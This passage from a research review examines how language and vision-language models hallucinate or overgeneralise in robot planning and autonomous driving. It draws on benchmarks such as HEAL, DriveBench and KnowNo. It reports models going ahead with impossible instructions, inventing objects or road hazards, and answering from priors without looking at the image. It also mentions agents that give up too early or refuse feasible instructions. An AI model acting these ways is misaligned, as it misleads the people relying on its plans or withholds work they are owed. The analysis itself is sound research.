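In the main tests of *HEAL*, the language model receives an instruction and a text description of the room. The description lists each object with its current state and the states it can take, such as a washing machine that is off and can be on. On a real robot, perception software would produce this list from camera images. The model returns a goal in Linear Temporal Logic, a formal notation for what should become true. Some entries in the goal pair an object with a target state, such as (washing machine, on), and others relate two objects, such as (soap, inside, washing machine). Later modules work out the robot's movements from this goal, so any mistake in it carries over to them.

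An output counts as a hallucination if it mentions an object that is not on the list or a state that the list does not allow. This is a narrow version of the working definition that a script can check by comparing names.

The check treats the list as a complete record of the objects in the room. In a real home, the list covers only what the camera has seen, and someone who says "turn on the washing machine" probably owns one. The instruction therefore suggests that the list is incomplete, which would make the problem context misalignment. The robot should look in the next room or ask, but the goal notation cannot express either action.

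### Four kinds of mismatch

The researchers created 2,574 prompts by altering either the instruction or the list in existing tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

- **Distractor.** GPT-4o adds up to three absent objects to the instruction. "Find the basket of clothes" becomes "Find the basket of clothes past the microwave", although the list contains no microwave.
- **Removed object.** The list loses an object that the task requires.
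- **Synonyms.** The list uses different names, such as "washer" for the washing machine and "detergent" for the soap.
- **Contradiction.** A list from an unrelated scene replaces the original. The robot has to put soap into a washing machine in a room that contains only a table and a plate.

The original goal is still correct with distractors and synonyms. When an object is removed or there is a contradiction, *HEAL* treats making no plan as the correct response. That is clearly right for the contradiction, but more debatable when a single object is missing. Someone who had run out of soap might reasonably load the washing machine anyway and mention the problem.

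### Counting invented objects

The main measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which researchers developed for image captions. It divides the number of hallucinated objects by the total number mentioned.

Suppose the instruction is to wash some clothes with soap, and the researchers have deleted the soap and the washing machine from the list. The model's goal mentions five objects: a basket, a jacket, a shirt, a pair of trousers and the washing machine. Only the washing machine is not on the list, so CHAIR is 1/5, or 20%. If the goal mentioned five more objects from the list, CHAIR would fall to 10%, but the robot would still look for the missing washing machine.

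Because of this sensitivity to length, *HEAL* also reports POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which checks whether the output mentions each object known to be missing. In the example, the output mentions the washing machine but not the soap, so POPE is 50%. Neither figure gives the share of plans that would fail.

### What the models did

The study tested 12 models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows the percentage of mentioned objects that were hallucinated in VirtualHome.

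| Model | Released | Original tasks | Removed object | Synonyms | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 3.7 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 4.4 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | September 2024 | 3.6 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 2.1 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Mistral Large | November 2024 | 1.6 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 47.1 |
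| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 1.5 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | January 2025 | 19.7 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | January 2025 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 14.6 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 1.6 | 21.1 | 14.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | April 2025 | 0.5 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
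| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | April 2025 | 1.3 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |

The contradiction raised the hallucination rate for every model, from 1.5% to 37.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models generally hallucinated less, but Mistral Large hallucinated more under contradiction than the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and did so twice as often with extended reasoning as without.

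The DeepSeek models' written reasoning suggests how reasoning can make hallucination worse. In one example, the model writes that the washing machine is not on the list and that this is a problem. It then writes that "perhaps the washing machine is part of the scene" and includes it in the goal.

Hallucination was less common overall in BEHAVIOR than in VirtualHome. BEHAVIOR's instructions are also more literal, for example telling the robot to put a modem under a table. When instructions contradicted the scene, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash hallucinated no objects, but 73.1% of the objects mentioned in Gemma 2 9B's goals were missing from the scene. Its POPE score in the same test was only 19.7%, because its goals mentioned few of the missing objects.

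In the distractor tests, the larger models mostly ignored the added objects, with hallucination rates of 2.2% for Claude and 2.9% for GPT-4o, while the smaller models had rates between 25% and 49%. But a counted hallucination does not always make the robot fail. In one published example, the instruction was to shelve some books without bumping into a printer, in a room with no printer. The model added the condition that the robot must not touch the printer. This counts as a hallucination, although a robot cannot violate the condition and would shelve the books correctly.

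### Real objects in a wrong plan

In the contradiction condition, every object on the list comes from an unrelated scene, so any listed object that a goal mentions will usually be irrelevant to the task. A low hallucination rate can therefore mean either that the model declined or that it planned with irrelevant objects.

Among the contradiction outputs that contained no hallucination, the share that were refusals or empty plans was 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19% for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large. When an object was removed, the share was 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 10% for the other four.

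The published examples of wrong plans come from Claude and Gemini, the models most resistant to hallucination. In one, the instruction was to turn on a washing machine. The list contained a bathroom and a shower, and the model set the goal of turning on the shower. In another, the instruction was to pick up a cat and stroke it. The model wrote that there was no cat and the goal could not be fulfilled, then set the goal of picking up some clothes.

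The shower is on the list, so choosing it is not a hallucination. The model's choice of object does respond to the evidence, since it would presumably have turned on the washing machine if that were on the list. But it makes a plan in both cases, when it should decline if the washing machine is missing. In that sense, it has overgeneralised the rule that an instruction calls for a plan.

This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented object. Checking each name against the scene list would block a goal that mentions a missing washing machine, but not one that mentions the shower, which is on the list. Catching the shower error would require comparing the goal with the purpose of the instruction, much as the drone system uses its map to test whether a search area makes sense. None of these plans ran on a robot or in a simulator, so the study shows wrong decisions but not their physical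 results.

Even for the unaltered tasks, goals without hallucinated objects were often wrong. In VirtualHome, only about 28% of the entries in Claude's goals of this kind matched the reference goal, and they covered up to about 68% of the reference. Some of the extra entries may have been harmless.

### Synonyms that count as hallucinations

Claude's rate was highest, at 31%, when the instruction used synonyms for the objects in the list. In one example, the instruction mentions soap, a bucket and a sink, and the list contains detergent, a pail and a basin. The model's goal puts the detergent in the pail but places the "bucket", a name that is not in the list, next to the basin.

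When a model refers to a bucket that the context lists under another name, this is not a hallucination by the working definition, because the context does support the bucket's existence. It can still cause a failure, since software that matches names exactly would find no bucket. The software would probably report an error, which is easy to notice. A table of equivalent names would fix many of these cases but would not help with an invented washing machine, so reporting both with the same measure is misleading.

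Some of the substitutions also change the task. GPT-4o chose the synonyms, and its prompt included an example that replaced "dining room" with "mess hall". Soap and detergent are not always interchangeable either, so a model may be right to distinguish them.

### Correcting the model and showing it the room

The researchers tried two kinds of feedback on three small models in VirtualHome. The first was a general message saying that the model's answer did not fit the scene, with a request to revise it. The second was a specific message listing the missing objects.

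| Model | Contradiction, no feedback | General message | Specific message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.5% | 19.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.6% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.6% | 18.9% | 20.8% |

The specific message brought all three models below 5% for distractors but helped much less under contradiction. Although a plan can still work after a microwave is removed from the goal, removing everything the task needs leaves no plan at all, and the models rarely accepted that outcome. Software that can name the missing objects can also block the plan, so self-correction adds little to a lookup for this fault. The experiment did not include Claude.

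Adding a picture to the text description of the scene reduced hallucination somewhat. Three small vision-language models took only the distractor test, with the scene given as a picture, as text or as both. Gemma 3 12B mentioned 37% of the absent objects with the picture alone, 33% with text alone and 24% with both. The other two models showed the same order with smaller gains. Testing removed objects this way would have meant changing the simulated rooms, which the researchers left for later.

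*3D-VCD* (2026) addresses the problem in agents that use three-dimensional scene data. Its method intervenes while the model generates its answer, on the grounds that retraining does not carry over well to cluttered and unfamiliar homes.

### Tests on newer models

All the models in *HEAL* date from 2024 or early 2025. The closest test of newer models is *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), which paired 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Of the instructions, 1,250 referred to an object missing from the photograph. Others were ambiguous, contradictory or physically impossible.

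| Model | Declined or asked when the object was missing | Declined or asked overall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (preview) | 31.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 12.9% |

Stronger models have appeared since, but these figures are good evidence that the problem persisted after the 2024 models. More reasoning again did not help, as GPT-5.4 Mini declined 12.7% of the missing-object instructions with reasoning off and 4.6% at the highest setting.

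Only some of these failures involve invented objects. A language model sorted the cases in which GPT-5.4 went ahead, and the largest group, 964 cases, were arbitrary choices, such as picking one of several wooden blocks. In 430 cases the model described a target that was not in the picture, such as a red card beside a box. In another 287 it proposed to search for the object and then continue with the task. The benchmark also counts this as a failure, though it may be the most useful response in a real home.

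The standard prompt also pushed models towards action by telling them to describe what they would do to complete the task and to be "action-oriented". When Yeke and colleagues added that declining was valid and expected, the rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6.

That is a large effect for a few lines of text, but it probably overstates what a robot maker would gain, because the added text lists nearly the same situations as the benchmark's own categories. Every instruction in the benchmark also calls for restraint, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Excessive refusal is a risk in practice. *VLN-NF* reports that giving a navigation agent a "not found" option can make it give up before it has searched properly. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity-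 and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) analysed the 12 worst plans and found that the planner went ahead with a still-unclear instruction in five and refused a feasible one in two.

### Why models rarely refuse

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucination by how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average, however small the chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way, and developers who optimise for such scores produce models that guess.

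Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so the same guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 on average. Answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. Ideally, they would match the deduction to the real harm of an error, but they consider this impractical for general benchmarks because harm varies so much between uses. A household robot has a narrower range of uses, so its maker could at least set a higher threshold for running water than for moving a book.

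The argument carries over to robot planning fairly well. Every original task behind *HEAL* has a goal to find, so an empty plan is never correct. The effect of permission in the prompt also fits, since it suggests that models can often recognise an impossible instruction but do not treat declining as an option. The argument fits the cat example less well, because the theory concerns guessing under uncertainty and the model stated outright that there was no cat. Its response looks more like a habit of always producing a plan than a guess.

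### Asking for help

A robot could also ask a person when it is unsure, provided it can tell that it is. A language model's confidence figures are a poor guide, because they can be high for wrong answers. KnowNo, the system in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how much confidence is enough.

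For each step, the language model writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability *f*(*x*, *y*) to each option *y* in situation *x*. Beforehand, the researchers collect *N* example situations and label the correct option in each. Every example *i* gets a score *κ*ᵢ = 1 − *f*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), which is high when the model gave the correct option little confidence. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉, where *ε* is the error rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is *q̂*. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that passes the threshold:

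*C*(*x*) = { *y* : *f*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 1 − *q̂* }

If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help. The set *C*(*x*) contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − *ε*.

Suppose the threshold is set from nine past situations, with an accepted error rate of 20%. The model's confidence in the correct option was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10. Each situation's score is 1 minus that confidence. The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth-lowest score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, so the confidence threshold is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. Someone then tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.50, the metal bowl 0.38 and the other options 0.12 in total. Both bowls are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If there were only a plastic bowl and the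 model gave it 0.90, the robot would go ahead without asking.

The guarantee holds because the new situation comes from the same source as the nine old ones. Its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. This is true even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. If the model is poor, the threshold drops, more options pass and the robot asks more often.

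Ren and colleagues tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of choosing a correct plan in 85% of trials. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and completed the task in 76%. Task completion could fall below the target because the guarantee does not cover failed grasps. The robot asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, it completed the task in 51%. The language model was PaLM 2, from 2023, and a better one would presumably need to ask less often.

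### Where the guarantee weakens

Suppose the nine past situations all came from kitchens where the requested object was present. In a new home, someone asks for a bowl and there is none. The model assigns 0.85 to putting a plate in the microwave and 0.05 to "an option not listed here". Only the plate option passes the threshold, so the robot heats the plate without asking. The formula's 80% guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same source as the old ones, and this one does not. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that after such a shift "these guarantees collapse". They propose a more cautious version for motion planning that allows for differences between the calibration data and the real environment.

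Including missing objects among the calibration examples would help, but the guarantee applies only to the average over all instructions. If one instruction in ten names a missing object, a robot could mishandle all of those instructions and still meet an 80% success target. To guarantee a success rate on those instructions, developers would have to calibrate for them separately.

The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects fully. If the perception software misses the metal bowl, the ambiguity does not appear in the text, and nothing prompts the robot to ask. Conformal prediction can therefore catch some hallucinations and wrong guesses, but it does not protect against context misalignment absent from the examples.

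The practical effect of a shift varies. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained a small language model to ask for help less often. With a target of 95% correct missions, the model needed help at every step before training, at 12.7% of steps after ordinary training, and at 9.7% after training that penalised unnecessary questions. The paper then tested the model, without recalibrating it, on a grid with traffic cones, hydrants and cars instead of keys, balls and boxes. It still got 98.1% of 80 missions right. Nothing guaranteed that result, and the shift was mild, because the types of task stayed the same and the missions still involved objects that were present.

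KnowNo relies on the person to answer correctly, and *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) looks for questions that people find easy to answer. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calibrates a vision-language model that judges the predicted outcomes of several candidate movements, so that it can reject them all when none would work. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) replaces a single uncertainty score with separate signals for ambiguity, hallucination and conflict. This seems particularly useful for missing objects, because the question "Which bowl?", which helps when there are two bowls, is confusing when there are none.

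### Navigation with parts of the picture missing

A robot looking for a missing object has to move through places it has not yet seen. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reasoning in models from 2024 and 2025, as part of a set of six navigation tasks. They ran each model 100 times per task.

In one task, the model draws a route on a map made of text characters, in which some cells are marked as unknown. The model can avoid these cells on one map, but on another, every route to the goal crosses at least one. On the second map, an answer counts as correct if the model assumes that unknown cells are passable and draws a route, or if it assumes that they are blocked and reports that no route exists.

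| Model | Hardest fully known map | Unknown cells avoidable | Unknown cells unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 90% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are weak evidence of how those three models handle missing information, because the models also failed on the harder maps where no information was missing. When GPT-5 could avoid the unknown cells, it stated in every run that they were not passable. When it could not avoid them, it reported that no route existed in only 27% of runs, so in most of its successful runs it must have gone through an unknown cell, dropping the assumption that would have kept it from the goal. The scoring allows this, and it is reasonable for a robot that checks each cell before entering. For a robot that treats the route as safe, the plan relies on something that the context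 does not establish, as in the washing machine example.

In another task, the model sees a sequence of frames from a walk with one frame missing and picks the missing frame from two candidates. GPT-5 chose correctly in 92% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 68%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 12%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Such low scores probably reflect unusable answers as well as wrong choices, since some models refused to answer and others chose a nonexistent candidate "(c)".

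The fire evacuation task gives the model a written description of a burning building and four directions to choose from. In the harder version, the person also mentions important thesis materials elsewhere in the building. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in 67% of runs. In 32% it sent the person towards the documents, a mistake about priorities rather than the facts of the scene. In the remaining 1% it chose a server room, which was one of the four answers but was not in the description. All 100 runs used the same prompt, so the percentages measure how consistently each model handled this one fire, and a different wording could change them considerably.

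## Driving models that answer without looking at the road

Many questions about traffic have a usual answer. Most cars in view are driving straight ahead, and most foggy scenes call for a lower speed. A vision-language model can therefore often be right without using the image. It may rely on a language prior, such as the link between "fog" and "slow down" in its training text. It may also have an answer bias, a tendency to give the same answer, such as "yes", to all kinds of questions. Both make the model overgeneralise when the scene is an exception, for example when the car ahead is turning.

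### How guessing pays

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) examined DriveLM, a widely used set of questions about recorded driving scenes. One group of questions gives the position of a car in the image and asks whether it is going ahead, turning left or turning right. "Going ahead" is correct so often that a model can score over 90% on these questions by always giving that answer.

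Training on such data does little to correct the habit, for a reason that Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, set out mathematically. The standard training loss penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The best model that uses the image can improve on the best model that ignores it by only

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

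The first term is the uncertainty about the answer *A* given only the question *Q*, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the image *V* is also given. Suppose 90% of cars are going ahead, 5% are turning left and 5% are turning right, and the image always determines the answer. The difference is 0.57 bits per question. If the three answers were equally common, it would be 1.58 bits, so with the unbalanced data a model gains only about a third as much from learning to read the image.

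A final score can hide that a model ignores the image. In a hypothetical test, the question is "Should the driver slow down?" for each of 100 scenes, and the correct answer is yes in 80 of them. One model always answers yes. Another uses the image and answers correctly in 80% of the yes scenes and 80% of the no scenes, so both models score 80%.

| | Always says "slow down" | Uses the image |
|---|---|---|
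| Correct where the driver should slow down | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Correct where the driver should not | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Yes–no gap | +100 points | 0 points |

The yes–no gap is the accuracy on "yes" scenes minus the accuracy on "no" scenes, and it distinguishes two models that the overall score cannot. Testing them with a blank image would also distinguish them, because the model that always gives the same answer would still score 80%, while the other would lose the information it uses to answer.

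### DriveBench

To test for this, Xie and colleagues built DriveBench. They selected 200 moments from DriveLM to give a more even mix of answers, and dropped cases that confused even people. They gave 1,261 questions about these moments to 12 models: GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two driving models. They tested the models with normal images, with 15 kinds of image damage, such as fog and lost frames, and in a text-only condition where every image was black. The benchmark's 19,200 images come from only 200 moments, each seen by six cameras in 16 versions.

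The most striking result comes from the original, unbalanced questions. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a driving model, DriveLM-Agent, on DriveLM. They then removed its visual input by zeroing either every pixel, which gives a black image, or the features that the image encoder passes to the language model.

| Input to DriveLM-Agent | What is the other car doing? | What will this car do? |
|---|---|---|
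| Normal images | 95.6% | 58.8% |
| Black images | 64.9% | 28.2% |
| No visual features | 90.7% | 35.9% |
| Random guessing | 27.6% | 23.4% |

Without any visual features, the model lost only five points on the questions about other cars, because it had learned the most common answer. Black images lowered its score much more, probably because the encoder still turns them into features, which make the model less likely to give its usual answer. A failed camera is more like a black image than like missing features, so the 90.7% figure is better evidence about the questions than about how a car would behave after a camera failure.

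The right-hand column shows that the same model did use its images when guessing worked less well. About 78.6% of the answers in that column involve going straight, but they also specify a speed, which is harder to guess. Accuracy was 23 points higher with normal images than with no features.

On the balanced questions about other cars, the models differed widely:

| Model | Normal images | Black images |
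|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed and still scored 50%, so that must be the correct answer to half of the questions. GPT-4o scored only nine points higher. People scored 93.3% on a small sample.

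GPT-4o scored 59.5% with black images, which shows that balancing the answers does not remove every clue. The question states which camera shows the car and where the car is in the image, and a model can guess from that. Without images, Qwen2-VL 7B's answers varied with the stated position.

The large drops at the bottom of the table may reflect better behaviour. Scores of 17.5% and 23.5% are below the one-third expected from random guessing among three options, which suggests that these models often declined to choose. Declining is the right response to a black image, but the test marks it as wrong.

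A model that scores the same with and without images may still be using them, since it could be getting different questions right each time, but its score is not evidence that it does. The same holds for longer answers, which Xie and colleagues graded with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o's planning answers received 75.8 points out of 100 with normal images and 73.2 with black ones.

### Changed weather and negated questions

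Changing something in the scene is a more direct test than removing it. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) does both, using 520 images: 248 photographs of bad weather, clear days and junctions, 200 front-camera images from the recordings behind DriveLM, and 72 clear scenes that software had altered to show fog, rain or snow. The 26,788 yes/no questions require a driver's judgement, such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?"

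Six open models took the test. The last three columns of the table, like the first, refer to the weather questions.

| Model | Accuracy, weather | Accuracy, junctions | Yes–no gap | Answers that changed with the weather | Accuracy, negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 63.7% | +29.5 | 13.4% | 36.6% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 73.5% | −42.0 | 28.1% | 43.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 71.1% | +2.0 | 39.3% | 48.6% |
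| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 80.2% | +18.4 | 27.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 78.9% | −6.2 | 34.2% | 73.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3% | 73.5% | −7.0 | 32.6% | 44.2% |

SmolVLM and PaliGemma have the same accuracy on the weather questions, but SmolVLM answers "no" so often that it gets only 43.8% of the "yes" cases right. The published figures imply that about 46% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would score about 54%, six points below Moondream.

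The comparison is worse for the models on another set of questions, about where other road users are and what they will do. The correct answer to about three-quarters of these questions is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score about 75%. Only one of the six models, Qwen2.5-VL, scored higher, at 78.8%.

Given a blank image in place of the photograph, models often responded with confident driving advice instead of pointing out that they had no image, and at other times they refused to answer. The main paper describes these results in words, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is. When models had an image but answered wrongly, they tended to cite general safety rules or hazards that were not there, such as a wet road. An invented wet road is a hallucination, and here it seems to justify an answer that the model would have given anyway.

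The changed-weather test is close to the two-run test for overgeneralisation because it alters the evidence and keeps the rest of the scene the same. The six models changed their answers in 29% of cases on average. Gangisetty and colleagues interpret this as weak sensitivity to the scene, but the figure includes every changed answer, whether or not the correct answer changed. Fog should change the answer about headlights, but not necessarily the answer about whether a traffic light is present. Random yes-or-no answers would change half the time, and so would look more responsive than those of any of the six models. A cleaner test would count only the questions where the weather reverses the correct answer.

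Moondream is the clearest case of overgeneralisation. It rarely changed its answer with the weather, and it scored 80.2% on night scenes but only 36.6% on clear days, when many precautions are unnecessary. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that all six models did better at night because "yes" is then usually right. That does not explain why SmolVLM, which favours "no", still scored 79.6% at night, which may be because darkness is easy to recognise.

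Negated questions test whether a model reads the question correctly. A model that ignored the word "not" would give the same answer to a question and its negation, so its two accuracies would add up to 100%. Moondream's add up to 97% and Qwen2.5-VL's to 150%. LLaVA-OneVision, the most accurate model on the ordinary weather questions, fell to 44.2% on the negated ones. The model may well have seen the road correctly but misread the question. Such a mistake still counts as overgeneralisation, since the instruction is part of the context, but a better camera or image encoder would not fix it.

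Software derived each answer in the answer key by applying fixed rules to existing labels, such as the weather and the state of the traffic lights. The key therefore cannot easily include the rare scenes that are exceptions to those rules, where overgeneralisation does the most harm.

### When caution is the right answer

A bias towards "slow down" may not be a fault. In the invented test, the constant model slows down needlessly in 20 scenes. The model that uses the image does so in 4, but fails to slow down in 16 scenes where it should. If a missed slowdown does more harm than a needless one, the constant model is safer, even though it never uses the image.

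Slowing down is probably the best policy when the camera image is black, but a developer can write that policy in one line of ordinary code. The system also has to detect that the camera feed is lost, so that the car can stop safely or hand over control. A model that recommends slowing down because of an imaginary wet road conceals the fault. In normal traffic, a car that brakes for everything also obstructs the road and makes rear-end collisions more likely.

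These tests cannot measure such consequences because they are open-loop. A model's answers also do not establish how it would steer. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), for instance, found no correlation between question accuracy and errors in the planned path.

A model can also score well on open-loop planning by guessing. According to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a driving model trained on text alone matched or exceeded the planning scores of a version that had images. The text included the car's own motion and recent history. A recorded car usually keeps moving much as it was, so this information helps a lot in predicting its path until something unexpected appears in the road.

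### Larger and newer models

None of the six models in the weather study has more than 8 billion parameters, and the DriveBench models date from 2024 or earlier, but size alone does not remove the problem. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested models including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B on spatial questions without images. Removing the images barely changed scores on some tasks and lowered others by up to 60 points. Gemma4-31B still scored 100% on one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout.

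The same is true of leading commercial models from late 2025. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six general and medical question sets. In every case, the model achieved more than half of its accuracy with images when it had no images. This shows that the questions are guessable, but not that the models disregard an image that contradicts their guess.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested that directly with odd pictures, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They kept only the pictures for which a model gave the expected answer without seeing the image. When shown the image, Gemini 4 Argon followed it in 95.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 92.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 90.1%. Eleven smaller open models did so in 64% to 82% of cases. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered in different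 formats, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress.

A failure rate of 5% to 10% would still be high for a car, though these pictures are a poor guide to the rate on roads. In the open-model tests, the surprising object typically filled about a tenth of the picture, whereas a pedestrian 60 metres away fills far less. Shrinking the object weakened the preference for the image-based answer in the four open models tested, and blurring the picture lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of image-based answers to 76.1%. Sharpening the object did not help the open models. Strengthening the internal components that carry the image's evidence into the answer corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases in which a model had favoured the expected answer over the image-based one.

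The best evidence on strong models in traffic comes from Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Answer Come From?*. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude six camera views and 122 questions about possible conflicts with other road users. The models had to name the camera that showed the evidence and then choose an answer.

| Model | Named the right camera | Right answer when given the right camera | Right camera and right answer |
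|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 86.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini | 74.1% | 89.3% | 68.8% |
| Claude | 82.6% | 89.3% | 73.2% |

The last column is close to the product of the other two. Once these models had found the right camera, they answered about as well as when the researchers supplied it, so finding the evidence was the main difficulty. The models sometimes answered correctly but named the wrong camera, and they named the front camera too often. Most of what matters to a driver is in front, and the models applied that pattern to the exceptions too. However, a wrong camera name is weaker evidence than a blank-image test that a model answered without looking, because the model may use one view and report another.

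### Making the image count

Some of the problem lies in how developers write the questions. In *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kulgod, Ye and colleagues at Zoox, a robotaxi company, had Gemini 2.5 write the wrong answers for four-option questions about other vehicles' manoeuvres. A small model fine-tuned on these questions scored 91.9% with the video blanked out, against 25% for guessing. It had learned to recognise the style of the wrong answers, a clue that balancing the answers would not remove.

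They then took the wrong options from correct answers to other clips, so that all four options had the same origin. Accuracy without video fell to 27.9%. Accuracy with video also fell, from 93.8% to 75.7%, which suggests how much of the earlier score came from wording. They also trained the image encoder and hid the options during part of the training, so that the model had to produce its own answer. This raised accuracy with video to 92.1%, while accuracy without video stayed near chance, at 29.9%.

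Some questions also offered "agent not visible" as an option. With the video blanked out, the model trained on the new questions chose this option almost every time it was available. Training on questions that offer a way to report missing evidence can therefore teach a model to use it. By contrast, training on reference answers that cannot be inferred from the images teaches a model to guess, and *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) criticises existing driving tests for containing many such answers.

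*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) pairs each question with images that support an answer and images that do not. A model must answer in the first case, decline in the second and locate the relevant evidence. The best model without fine-tuning on such pairs did all of this for 21.6% of questions. Fine-tuning raised Gemma-4-12B to 63.3%, though the test scenes came from the same dataset and the questions were of the same kinds as in training.

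Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline to answer when the image was blank or belonged to a different question. Across ten base models, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer gave unsupported answers about blank images, and most remaining errors involved a mismatched image of the same type, such as another patient's X-ray. General refusal training did not have this effect, and the models had to be trained on the same question with different images.

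The method covers medical scans, documents and video rather than driving, and it makes models decline some valid questions. One model declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid questions across four training runs that differed only in their random seed. A developer would have to measure this rate after each run, because a driving model that declined a quarter of valid questions would leave the car on its fallback system much of the time.

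## Driving models given a damaged or incomplete view

A blank image is an extreme case. On the road, a camera more often loses part of its view to darkness, glare, dirt or another vehicle. The image then still contains some evidence, but may lack the part the decision depends on.

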